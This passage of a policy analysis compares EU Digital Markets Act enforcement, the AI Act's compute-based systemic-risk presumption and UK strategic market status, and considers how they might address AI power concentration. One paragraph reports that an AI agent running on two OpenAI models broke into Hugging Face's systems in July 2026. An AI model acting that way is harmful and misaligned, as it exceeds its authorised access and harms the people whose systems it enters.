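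The Android objection is weaker for ordinary functions, such as a wake word, than for screen automation. An assistant that can read a screen and press buttons in a banking app could do real damage if its developer were careless or a criminal manipulated the assistant. The Commission responded by allowing certification for the riskiest features. Google can fairly say the certification system is untested, but Google itself will write the first draft of the standards.

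### What a new category would take

The search and assistant categories leave out some important AI businesses. For example, a company that sells developers access to a language model may run neither a search engine nor a virtual assistant, even if thousands of apps depend on its model. The EU would have to amend the DMA to make such services their own category.

Under Article 19, the Commission can open a market investigation into whether to add a service to the Act's list of core platform services, or whether the existing duties fail to address an unfair practice or a barrier to competition. It should publish a report within 18 months. If it finds a gap, it can accompany the report with either a proposal to amend the law or a draft delegated act.

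Only an amendment can add a category of core platform service or an entirely new duty. A delegated act under Article 12 is quicker and can adjust the duties in Articles 5 and 6 in these ways:

| What a delegated act can do | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|
| Extend a duty from some core platform services to others | Apply the rule on fair conditions of access to virtual assistants |
| Extend a duty to other business users or end users | Give AI developers a right that only some other businesses have |
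| Specify how gatekeepers must meet a duty | Set rules for showing sources in AI summaries |
| Extend a duty to other services that support a core platform service | Extend the ban on forced use of a gatekeeper's payment or login system to its AI tools |
| Extend a duty to other types of data | Cover records of conversations with a chatbot |
| Add conditions to a duty | Require a clearer consent screen for AI training |
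| Apply a rule about several core platform services to a gatekeeper's other services | Stop a gatekeeper from making its AI app a condition for using a listed service |

The Commission has not proposed any of the possible uses in the right-hand column. A firm could challenge an ambitious one by arguing that it in effect creates a new duty. A delegated act would bind only designated gatekeepers, so it could restrict how Google uses Gemini but could not extend the DMA to a model developer that is not a gatekeeper.

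An amendment would be slow. The DMA took 21 months from proposal to signature. If an AI amendment followed an 18-month investigation, took as long as the DMA and applied at once, notification and designation would take about four more months for a firm that met the thresholds. The firm would then have six months to comply. On this 49-month timeline, an investigation that opened in January 2027 would lead to the first duties in February 2031. A short amendment might pass faster than a whole new law, but governments could also use it to reopen other parts of the DMA.

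### Whether to bring more AI services under the DMA

The Commission concluded in April 2026 that the DMA was "fit for purpose" and did not need amending. It promised to treat AI as a priority, assess whether some AI services are virtual assistants under the Act, and consider whether to update the Act's duties. Cloud computing and AI had been the most prominent subjects in its public consultation, where respondents called for it to widen the Act's scope and apply the Act more fully to both.

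The European Parliament asked the Commission to deal with AI services "in a timely way" and warned that AI search tools and assistants were becoming new gateways to information and commerce. It also worried that gatekeepers could use data and distribution from several services to develop AI that newcomers cannot match. But it did not ask for a new category, and in its resolution it advised against reopening the DMA's scope unless enforcement gaps or significant market developments clearly justified it. The Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigned for the cloud designations, wants the EU to widen the scope to cover AI.

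Those who want early action can cite Google Search, which the Commission says has held more than 90% of the European market for decades. The EU is only now forcing Google to share the data that helped it keep that position. Assistants that remember their users' preferences and connect to their email, calendars and shopping accounts may be even harder to leave than a search engine. By the time three years of user numbers show that an assistant is entrenched, the best time to act may have passed.

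Some academics and industry groups consider designation premature. ChatGPT search grew from 11.2 million to 159.1 million monthly users in the EU in less than two years. That growth shows that a newcomer could still enter a market alongside Google, and another might challenge OpenAI in the same way. Besides user numbers, officials would need to know how many people use several assistants, how often they switch, and how much they lose by switching to decide whether designation is premature.

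The critics also say that designation could hurt the firms most likely to challenge existing gatekeepers. ByteDance made the same argument about TikTok and lost, but the argument is stronger for OpenAI in one respect. If OpenAI were designated as a search engine, Article 6(11) would require it to share search data with any competing search engine that asked, including Google. Google could then get data from its main new rival through a duty that legislators introduced to weaken Google's data advantage.

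That is a good reason not to apply every search duty to OpenAI automatically, but a weaker reason to leave it unregulated. The lighter tier would avoid the problem because it does not include Article 6(11). Designation as a virtual assistant would also avoid it, while requiring OpenAI to open the assistant's features to other firms and let users change its defaults. The April review gives no date for the Commission's assessment of the virtual assistant category.

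## How fast the regime works and what it has changed

The case for regulating AI services early depends on the Commission being able to act before a market tips. Official dates show how quickly it has acted so far.

| Step | Started | Ended | Time taken | Target in the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First designations | 2 May 2023 | 5 September 2023 | 4 months | 2 months to notify, then 45 working days |
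| First compliance deadline | 5 September 2023 | 7 March 2024 | 6 months | 6 months |
| iPadOS designation | 5 September 2023 | 29 April 2024 | Almost 8 months | 12 months |
| Specification decisions on Apple | 19 September 2024 | 19 March 2025 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Specification decisions on Google | 27 January 2026 | 16 July 2026 | 5½ months | 6 months |
| Non-compliance decisions on Apple and Meta | 25 March 2024 | 23 April 2025 | 13 months | 12 months |
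| Non-compliance decisions on Google | 25 March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 months | 12 months |
| Cloud designations | 18 November 2025 | 8 December 2026 | Almost 13 months | 12 months |
| Cloud compliance deadline | 8 December 2026 | 8 June 2027 | 6 months | 6 months |

The six-month and 45-working-day limits are binding, while the 12-month period is only a goal. The Commission has met every binding limit in the table but met the 12-month goal only for iPadOS. It missed that goal by a month or less for Apple, Meta and the cloud services, and by 16 months for Google.

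The Digital Markets Act does not limit how long the Commission can take to open a case. Google has had to share search data since March 2024, but the Commission waited almost 23 months to open specification proceedings. It then took less than six months to decide. Rivals should get the data in January 2027, 34 months after the obligation began, and the Commission faced a legal time limit for only about six of those months.

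The Commission also gave Meta more time to open Messenger to rival apps, and Meta published its terms in November 2024, eight months after those for WhatsApp.

Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes first Digital Markets Act review* reported that investigations were taking about twice the 12-month target. That was true of the three oldest open cases in April 2026. The two on Google had been open for 25 months, and the one on Apple's terms for rival app stores had been open for 22. The three investigations that had already ended took 13 months each.

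Some respondents to the Commission's consultation asked for binding deadlines in non-compliance cases, but the Commission saw no reason to change the rules. A binding deadline would need a consequence for missing it. If the case lapsed, a gatekeeper would gain by delaying it.

Even 28 months is quick by the standards of competition law. The Commission opened its earlier case on Google's shopping service in November 2010 and decided it in June 2017, more than six and a half years later. This comparison slightly overstates the DMA's speed advantage, because officials could use what they had learned about Google's search pages in the first case. In its April review, the Commission argued that achieving the DMA's results through competition cases would have taken much longer and cost more.

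Under their cloud designations, Amazon and Microsoft have to comply about 18½ months after the Commission opened its investigations. If the Commission opened a non-compliance case on the day compliance was due, and the case took 13 to 28 months, the decision would come between July 2028 and October 2029. So a disputed duty could remain unsettled for almost four years after the investigations opened.

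### The evidence that the DMA has changed anything

The Commission concluded in its review that the DMA had already had "a tangible positive impact", but it was assessing a law that it enforces itself, after only two years of compliance. Most of the details are in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* summarises that document as finding a net improvement on the situation before the DMA. Officials drew on gatekeepers' reports, their own monitoring and a public consultation with 319 contributions. People and firms with a strong interest in a law are the most likely to answer such a consultation.

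The table gives the main figures from the staff document. None of them is compared with a control group, a similar group that the DMA did not affect.

| Area | Reported effect | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Browser choice screens | 250% more new users for Aloha, 164% growth in new iPhone users for Opera, and twice as many daily iPhone users for Firefox in Germany and France | The browser companies |
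| Consent to combining data | More than 45% of users refuse at some gatekeepers, and up to 90% in some situations | The Commission, from its monitoring |
| Data portability | Thousands of users, and around 40 outside firms connected to the gatekeepers' systems | The Commission |
| Rival app stores on iPhones | The share of people who gave up while installing one store fell from 65% to 25% | Epic Games, the store's owner |
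| Google's search changes | 40% to 50% less unpaid search traffic for some retailers, and 20% to 30% less web traffic or direct sales for small hospitality firms | Trade associations and the firms themselves |

### Browser choice screens

The browser companies chose which numbers to publish and when. Opera announced its growth on 18 March 2024, 11 days after the duty began, so brief curiosity could explain it. A large percentage increase may also mean few people if a browser had few users to begin with.

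Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, provide much stronger evidence. They use a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that the rule affects:

Effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Suppose a browser's users rise from 100,000 to 230,000 where the law applies, and from 100,000 to 110,000 in a similar group elsewhere. The estimated effect is 130,000 − 10,000 = 120,000 users. The method assumes that without the law, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

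Starting 15 months after the duty began, Firefox use was 113% higher on iPhones and 12% higher on Android than the researchers estimate it would have been without the DMA, so the effect outlasted any initial curiosity. Apple showed the screen on phones people already owned, while Android showed it mostly on new ones, which is consistent with the larger effect on iPhones. The study's abstract lists no funder.

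The study shows that a choice screen can more than double the use of a small browser if enough people see it. Safari and Chrome may still have kept most of their lead, because a small share can more than double and still be small. The difference between the two systems also matters for AI assistants. If Google had to offer a choice of assistants but showed it only on new phones, most people would not see it for years.

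### Consent and data portability

The lack of a control group matters less for consent, because each refusal exercises a right that the DMA created. Many people refuse to let gatekeepers combine their data when they get a real chance to decline. But the wide range of refusal rates suggests that the result depends on the design of the consent screen. The Commission has set no target rate and judges only whether the choice is neutral.

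The Commission also claims that these refusals reduce gatekeepers' data advantages. That is plausible, but nobody can tell from refusal rates how large the reduction is. A gatekeeper can still combine the data of everyone who accepts, which may be enough to stay well ahead of a small rival.

Data portability has been used much less, by only thousands of people in a population of about 450 million. The benefits for businesses are easier to see. Apple created more than 50 new reports to help developers analyse how their apps perform. Amazon gives sellers in the EU free access to data that it charges for elsewhere, which suggests that it would not have made the data free without the DMA.

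Several of the DMA's duties help only people who act on them. In its April resolution, the European Parliament (2026) therefore called user awareness and interface design central to whether the law works. The Commission admits that many users and small businesses do not know their rights under it, and that gatekeepers often introduce improvements without saying the DMA required them.

### App stores and interoperability

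Before the DMA, iPhone owners could get ordinary apps only from Apple's App Store. Several other stores now operate on iPhones in the EU, including the Epic Games Store, Aptoide and AltStore. There is little data on how many people use them. Epic added new apps to its store every month in 2025, though fewer for iPhones than for Android.

Apple simplified the process for installing rival stores in July 2025, three months after the Commission told it that its terms for those stores appeared to break the law. Epic's figures show that the share of people who completed the installation then rose from 35% to 75%. Epic has fought Apple in court for years and had every reason to publicise how bad the old process was, but such a large change so soon afterwards is hard to explain without the redesign. It also shows how much a few extra screens can discourage people from making a choice that a gatekeeper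 formally allows.

Other rights have had little practical effect. Apple and Google no longer require developers to use their payment systems, but developers told the Commission that the app stores' steering terms still keep them from offering alternatives. Makers of browser engines, the software that displays web pages, report similar technical and contractual barriers.

Requests for interoperability have also had uneven results. Apple received 102 requests between 9 May and 31 December 2025, and Google's public list had 57 by March 2026. According to the firms' 2026 compliance reports, Apple had released solutions for 22 requests, Microsoft for seven and Google for none. Some requests may have been unreasonable or outside the scope of the duty, so the totals do not prove that Google broke the law.

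Some businesses have turned to national courts instead. The German email provider 1&1 sued Google for requiring people to use Gmail when they set up an Android phone. In August 2025 a court in Mainz ordered Google to stop. By April 2026 the Commission knew of close to ten cases based on the DMA in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Poland.

### Search traffic and app prices

The figures on search traffic are the weakest in the staff document. Trade associations for hotels, airlines and shops blame Google's DMA changes for their members' losses. But Google also introduced AI Overviews in the EU in March 2025 and AI Mode that October, and publishers complain that AI summaries reduce clicks. A hotel that lost 25% of its traffic over this period cannot tell from its own records how much of the loss each change caused.

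A better test would compare a hotel's visits from Google users in the EU with those from Google users elsewhere, before and after each change. Comparison sites could run the same test, since many say Google's changes helped them too little. If hotels lost about as many visits as comparison sites gained, the DMA would mainly have moved traffic from one group of businesses to another. The Commission had not approved any part of Google's design when the hotels complained, so their losses do not show what they would lose under full compliance.

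There is even less evidence on app prices. The staff document reports that a civil society organisation expects consumers to find cheaper subscriptions once gatekeepers comply, but it does not measure any change in prices. A good study would track the prices of the same apps inside and outside the EU, both in the stores and on developers' websites.

Lower prices are also an incomplete test of the steering rule. A developer that saves €1 in commission on a €10 subscription can cut the price, pay for improvements or keep the money, and any of these could leave it less dependent on the store.

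Comparisons with other countries miss the DMA's effect when a gatekeeper makes the same change everywhere. Because of work on the DMA, people worldwide can now move an eSIM (a digital SIM card) between iPhones and Android phones. A study that used American phone owners as its control group would wrongly find no effect.

Independent groups have published broader assessments. *First bloom* (2025), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, which supports strong enforcement, describes early successes and continuing problems. *DMA@2* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), presents the results of its work with gatekeepers, business users and regulators on how to evaluate the law. Respondents to the Commission's consultation suggested requiring gatekeepers to test their measures and publish the results. The Commission is considering a more structured way to measure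 the DMA's effects. It would need one well before its next review in 2029 to have reliable baseline figures.

### What compliance costs

Some gatekeepers told the Commission that the DMA creates high costs for them and for others, and argued for abolishing it or changing it substantially. The Commission accepts that compliance is costly but gives no total in its review. It replies mainly that legislators knew about these costs when they passed the law, and that only a handful of very large firms bear them. It expects the costs to fall as gatekeepers design products with the duties in mind from the start.

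The Commission also argues that up to 27 sets of national rules would have cost gatekeepers more. Twenty-seven is the worst case, in which every member country would have passed its own law.

The DMA imposes no compliance duties on small firms, but its effects still hurt some of them. Small developers told the Commission that unclear interoperability rules force them to spend heavily to use their rights. If the hotels are right about Google, they have lost customers because of a law meant to help businesses like them. Users also spend time on choice screens and consent requests. The Commission calls this inconvenience mostly temporary and sometimes blames it on the gatekeepers' designs.

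Gatekeepers and groups connected to them also say that regulators overestimate the demand for interoperability. The 102 requests Apple received in less than eight months suggest that developers want it, although making a request takes much less effort than building a product that people use. The evidence from messaging supports the gatekeepers' claim better, since only two small services had connected to WhatsApp by April 2026.

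Delayed products are another drawback of the regime. Apple is withholding Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU, which deprives people of a feature they might value, and the loss grows with each month of delay. A fair estimate of the loss caused by the regime would count only the delay that a firm willing to comply could not have avoided. Outsiders cannot work that out without the technical details of Apple's proposals to regulators.

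### Why enforcement slowed down

The Google cases took 15 months longer than Apple's steering case, and nine of those extra months came before the preliminary findings. Apple received the preliminary findings three months after that case opened and the decision ten months later. Google received its preliminary findings after 12 months and the decisions 16 months later.

Complexity explains part of the difference. Google Search affects comparison sites, hotels, airlines, shops and publishers, and a layout that helps one group may harm another. The Commission held several workshops so these groups could comment on Google's proposals. Apple's steering case was mainly a dispute between developers who wanted fewer restrictions and Apple, which wanted to keep them.

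Finding an acceptable design also took time, because officials have to test each new proposal and affected businesses can criticise it. Many comparison services accuse Google of using this process to delay compliance. The Commission itself wrote that some gatekeepers had adopted approaches that "may delay or limit effective implementation".

Gatekeepers reply that the duties are unclear, but by April 2026 none had asked the Commission for a specification decision, which exists to clarify them. Their reluctance is understandable, because such a decision is binding and could require more than the firm had offered. Still, a firm that wanted certainty above all would probably have asked for one.

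Officials also depend on help from outsiders, and some businesses fear that a gatekeeper will retaliate if it learns they complained. The Commission runs an anonymous reporting tool, which received 152 submissions between May 2024 and the publication of the staff document. Several led to investigations or added evidence to existing ones.

Staffing is harder to assess. According to the European Commission's annual report, the Belgian, Italian and Dutch competition authorities lent staff to the Commission for DMA investigations in 2025. The Commission's own teams may have been too small, or it may have wanted outside expertise, as with the Dutch officials who had studied the cloud market. The workload is large. Besides working on formal cases, officials have held hundreds of meetings with businesses that might benefit from the DMA, and 1,800 people registered for the 2025 compliance workshops.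 The Commission has not said that a shortage of staff delayed any particular decision.

### Pressure from the United States

All but one of the seven gatekeepers belong to American groups, and American politicians increasingly treat the DMA as a trade dispute. In *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 21 July 2026 that members of Congress wanted President Donald Trump to investigate the DMA and the Digital Services Act under Section 301. This part of US trade law lets the government respond to foreign practices it considers unfair, including with tariffs.

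The Commission fined Google later that week. Trump responded by threatening new tariffs (Campbell, *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*, 24 July 2026). He also announced a Section 301 investigation and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*.

These events show both an attempt to influence the Commission and the limits of that attempt. The Commission fined Google despite the lawmakers' demand, and in December it designated the cloud services of two other American firms, Amazon and Microsoft, despite the president's threat.

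The claim that American pressure delayed the Google decisions or kept the fines low is speculation. The 16-month wait is consistent with such pressure, but also with a difficult case involving many competing interests. The threats of 24 July came too late to affect Google's fines. All four fines under the DMA were almost the same share of each firm's turnover. Earlier pressure could have influenced them, but so could the Commission's stated view that the law was still new.

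Neither the April review nor the annual report gives tariffs as a reason for any delay. That is weak evidence that tariff threats had no effect, because an authority that had given in to them would be unlikely to admit it. Internal drafts showing that a decision was ready months earlier, or that officials had first proposed a higher fine, would be much stronger evidence that the threats did have an effect.

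The threats can also slow compliance without changing any decision in Brussels. A gatekeeper that expects a trade deal to weaken the DMA has a reason to keep a profitable practice for as long as it can. This, too, is an inference from incentives, and no gatekeeper has admitted to it.

Commission staff point out that US courts, following the US government's own case against Google, are preparing to open the search market in a similar way to the DMA's data-sharing duty. That makes it harder to describe this duty as an attack on American companies, though complaints about the fines remain.

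## Two other ways to designate: the EU AI Act and UK strategic market status

The DMA relies on numbers for most designations and on officials' judgement for the rest. The EU's AI Act relies mainly on one number, the computing power used to train a model, and it regulates the model's risks rather than its owner's market position. The UK's digital markets law uses a number only to exclude smaller firms and leaves everything else to an investigation.

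### The AI Act's presumption of systemic risk

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. It sets two levels of duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The table draws on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.

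| Training compute | Legal effect | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | The Commission normally treats it as a general-purpose model | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes that it presents "systemic risk" | Also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack |

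Systemic risk means large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples.

For many language models, a rough formula gives the training compute:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 60% of the systemic-risk threshold. Doubling the parameters raises the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

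A developer can do this calculation before training starts, so the law can require very early notice. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of it becoming known that it will. *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate computing resources in advance. Larkmere, the invented video-sharing firm, had to notify only after three full years above the user thresholds, whereas an AI developer may have to notify the Commission of a model that nobody uses yet.

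### How closely the AI Act follows the DMA

The AI Act's procedure is in the European Commission's *Article 52*, an official online copy of that provision.

| Step | DMA | AI Act | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A firm, for particular services | A single model | None |
| Concern | Weak contestability and unfairness | Large-scale harm | None |
| Presumption | Financial and user thresholds, with three years of user numbers | One compute threshold, crossed once | Partial |
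| Notification | Within two months | Within two weeks, possibly in advance | Close |
| Rebuttal | The firm argues that, exceptionally, its service fails the legal test | The provider argues that, exceptionally, its model presents no systemic risks | Very close |
| Time for the Commission to answer | 45 working days, or longer if it investigates | No deadline in Article 52 | None |
| Designation below the threshold | After a market investigation | By a Commission decision, with no separate investigation stage | Partial |
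| Changing the threshold | A new law | A delegated act | None |
| Leaving the list | On request if the facts have changed substantially, with a review every three years | For models the Commission chose to designate, a request with new reasons after six months | Partial |

The rebuttal clauses in the DMA and the AI Act are nearly identical. Both let a firm present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification, but the AI Act omits the word "manifestly" and the option of a market investigation. A high degree of plausibility is enough to obtain an investigation under the DMA, whereas a provider under the AI Act has to demonstrate that its model presents no systemic risks, or the Commission rejects the rebuttal. Proving that a capable model is harmless is probably harder than proving that few businesses depend on a messaging app.

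Another major difference is that the compute threshold can be changed. The European Commission says it may adjust the value or add further thresholds so that the presumption continues to cover only the most advanced models. This flexibility makes sense because training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold would cover more and more ordinary models. It also gives providers a reason to lobby the Commission for a higher threshold.

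In its guidelines on the lower threshold, the Commission called compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable option for now. Officials raised that threshold after a public consultation because the models on their list of examples that fell below the new level were research projects by academics and non-profits. As with the DMA, they adjusted the number to fit the cases they had in mind.

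The guidelines also allow exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can qualify with less than 10²³ FLOP.

### Designating a model below the threshold

The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. According to the Commission, autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A fairly small model that can operate other software for hours might therefore qualify.

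One of the AI Act's criteria resembles the DMA's test for an important gateway. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The DMA uses the same number but counts only active business users and adds a threshold for end users.

The DMA uses the number of business users as a proxy for dependence on a service, while the AI Act uses it as a sign of how far a fault or a dangerous capability could spread. The AI Act's presumption about reach does not settle the designation. A widely used but mediocre chatbot model could have 10,000 business customers and still present no systemic risk.

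The two laws can therefore reach opposite results for the same company. A start-up without customers takes on systemic-risk duties if it trains one very large model, while a firm that controls access to millions of customers through small models may have no such duties, even if those customers come to depend on it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

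Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order providers to reduce risks, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The €15 million figure applies only to providers with turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, 3% would be about €10.7 billion, less than a third of the maximum fine for a first breach of the DMA.

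The AI Act has lower fines than the DMA but a faster remedy against the product itself. On 11 September 2026 a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission can do this without the three earlier findings of breach that it needs for a structural remedy under the DMA.

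Officials sent their first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 providers received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

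The additional questions imply that the Commission has a working list of the models it considers systemic. Article 52 requires it to publish such a list, with protection for trade secrets, but it does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. Neither a count of notified models nor any rebuttal seems to be public. Outsiders can study the reasons for DMA designations in published decisions and court rulings. Without a comparable record for the AI Act, a developer that wants to contest the presumption cannot learn from others' attempts.

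The Commission's capacity is limited too. Its AI Office, which enforces these rules, has 145 staff, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for active enforcement, wants the office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

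In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The incident exposed a possible gap in the AI Act. Huxiu points out that the models were still in internal testing, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development before they reach the market. This exclusion is in some tension with the duty to notify the Commission before a model crosses the compute threshold. Whether the Act's other duties apply at that stage is open to interpretation, although some of the risks they address can arise before release.

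### Strategic market status in the United Kingdom

The UK Parliament passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act in 2024. It allows the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to give a firm "strategic market status" for a particular digital activity. As Parliament passed it, the law requires turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. A firm above that floor has nothing to notify or rebut, because no presumption arises. The CMA has to open an investigation and find two things:

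- The firm has substantial and entrenched market power in the activity, on an assessment that looks at least five years ahead.
- It holds a position of strategic significance, for example because of its size or because many other firms use the activity in their own business.

The CMA normally has nine months to decide, and a designation lasts five years. Unlike the DMA, the law has no closed list of service categories, so officials can define an activity to match the business that concerns them.

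The UK's experience challenges EU legislators' expectation that a full analysis of market power would take too long, which was why they avoided one. The CMA opened its investigation of Google's search business in January 2025 and designated it that October. According to AiSeek's *UK Competition Regulator Designates Apple With Strategic Market Status* (2026), the CMA opened its investigation of Apple's mobile platform on 23 January 2025 and finished on 22 October. The investigation of Google's mobile platform followed the same timetable. All three took about nine months, compared with almost 13 months for the EU's cloud cases.

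The comparison somewhat favours the UK, because the CMA had already studied online advertising and mobile platforms for years. A regulator new to a market would probably find a nine-month deadline much harder to meet.

### Duties written for each firm

In the UK, the CMA writes "conduct requirements" for each designated firm instead of applying a standard list of duties. It must consult on each requirement and show that it is proportionate. Unlike the DMA, the UK regime lets a firm defend conduct that breaches a requirement by proving that the benefits to users outweigh the harm and that the firm could not achieve them any other way.

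| Firm and activity | Status in December 2026 | Duties and commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Google, general search | Designated in October 2025 | Duties on publishers' content, fair ranking and data portability since June 2026 |
| Apple, mobile platform | Designated on 22 October 2025 | Commitments published in April 2026 on app review, data use and interoperability |
| Google, mobile platform | Designated on 22 October 2025 | Commitments published in April 2026 |
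| Microsoft, business software | Designation proposed on 16 October 2026 | None yet |
| Amazon and Microsoft, cloud services | Not designated | Voluntary commitments |

Because the CMA can write rules for one firm, it was able to address a specific complaint about Google Search without deciding whether an AI summary is a separate service. Publishers can now refuse to let Google use their content to power its AI features, according to Telecompaper's *CMA imposes new fair ranking, data portability requirements on Google Search*. The DMA does not explicitly give publishers this right, and it remains unclear how its ranking rule applies to AI summaries.

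Writing each duty individually takes time, however. Google's first search duties came about 17 months after the CMA opened its investigation, close to the 18½ months in the EU's cloud cases, which also lacked a presumption. The CMA also introduces its duties one at a time, whereas the DMA's all start together.

For example, the CMA (2026) published revised proposals on choice of search engine for Android phones and the Chrome browser on 23 September. On 5 November, more than a year after it had designated Google, it was still analysing the responses (Wraight, 2026, *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*).

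App stores have taken longer still. *Watchdog moves to crack Apple and Google's app store grip* (Young, 2026) reported on 30 June that the CMA wanted to let developers direct users to cheaper payment options outside the stores. The proposal was still undecided in early November, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Designates Google’s Mobile Platform for Five Years* (2026). The DMA's equivalent rule has bound Apple since March 2024.

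For both mobile platforms, the CMA began with commitments, which can take effect sooner than a contested rule. Apple and Google have a reason to keep them because the CMA can otherwise impose conduct requirements. The threat is weaker for a firm without a designation, which the CMA would first have to investigate for about nine months.

### Why the UK did not designate the cloud firms

The CMA chose voluntary commitments from Amazon and Microsoft over strategic market status for their cloud services. ICLE considers this the more proportionate response and argues that the CMA had a fuller record than the Commission. But the inquiry group that compiled much of that record recommended in July 2025 that the CMA prioritise investigating both firms for strategic market status. So the evidence alone did not require the milder response, and the CMA used its discretion over whether to investigate.

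The CMA then turned to Microsoft's business software. In October 2026 it proposed a designation, citing barriers to switching (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*). Officials are also examining bundling and the position of rivals to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The deadline for a final decision is 13 February 2027 (CMA, 2026, *Proposed decision*).

The designation would cover five digital activities, and the CMA may do further work on cloud licensing, interoperability and AI features (EconoTimes, *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision*, 2026). This could let the CMA address the higher prices Microsoft charges for its software on rival clouds without designating a cloud service. No DMA duty clearly covers those prices.

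### The three regimes compared

The UK entries on turnover, time limits and sanctions follow the 2024 Act as passed.

| | DMA | AI Act, systemic risk | UK strategic market status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Turnover or market value plus user numbers, or a market investigation | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, or a Commission decision | An investigation of a firm above the turnover floor |
| Room for judgement | Little above the thresholds, except in rebuttals, and much more below them | Little above the threshold, much more under Annex XIII | Wide, from the choice of firm to the definition of the activity |
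| Time to designation | Up to two months to notify plus 45 working days, or about 8 to 13 months by investigation so far | The presumption applies on crossing the threshold, with two weeks to notify. No deadline for other designations | About nine months so far |
| Tailoring of duties | One list for all gatekeepers, with details for one firm in specification decisions | One list for all providers, who can follow a code of practice or show compliance another way | The CMA writes duties for each firm |
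| Maximum sanction | A fine of 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeat, and a forced sale after systematic breaches | A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and recall of the model | A fine of 10% of worldwide turnover, and a forced sale after a separate investigation |

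## Applying the design to AI power concentration

An AI developer can gain power in ways that the DMA, the AI Act and the UK regime only partly measure. For instance, it may control a large share of the world's AI chips or keep its best models for its own use. A regime that responds to this kind of power could borrow the DMA's mechanisms, but some would transfer much better than others.

### Which parts would carry over

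Numerical thresholds let a regulator act quickly, and lawmakers can agree on them before anyone knows which firm will lead. The DMA's presumption worked much faster than the cloud investigations. But even though officials already knew roughly which firms they wanted to regulate, their thresholds covered Gmail and missed AWS. With AI, the inputs that matter also keep changing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It could outperform many leading models in coding and mathematics, yet it was almost certainly below the training compute threshold in a California bill of that year. A presumption would work best for AI if its thresholds were based on features of the firm, such as its spending, and if a regulator could update them.

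Placing the burden of proof on the firm makes even more sense for AI, because outsiders know far less about an unreleased model than about TikTok's audience. But the firm may have to prove a negative, and nobody has agreed on what evidence would show that a developer is not too powerful. The rebuttals that succeeded under the DMA were about narrower questions, such as whether a business can reach a Gmail user from another email provider. An AI regime would need similarly narrow questions, such as whether a firm controls the chips it owns or has leased them to others.

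Any threshold that lawmakers choose in 2026 may soon be out of date, so a regulator would also need a way to designate firms that fall below it. This power would let officials choose which firms to target. The Commission has not explained why it investigated AWS and Azure but not Google Cloud, and a government that wanted to punish an AI firm for its politics could use the same discretion. One safeguard would be to make the regulator review all firms of similar size at the same time.

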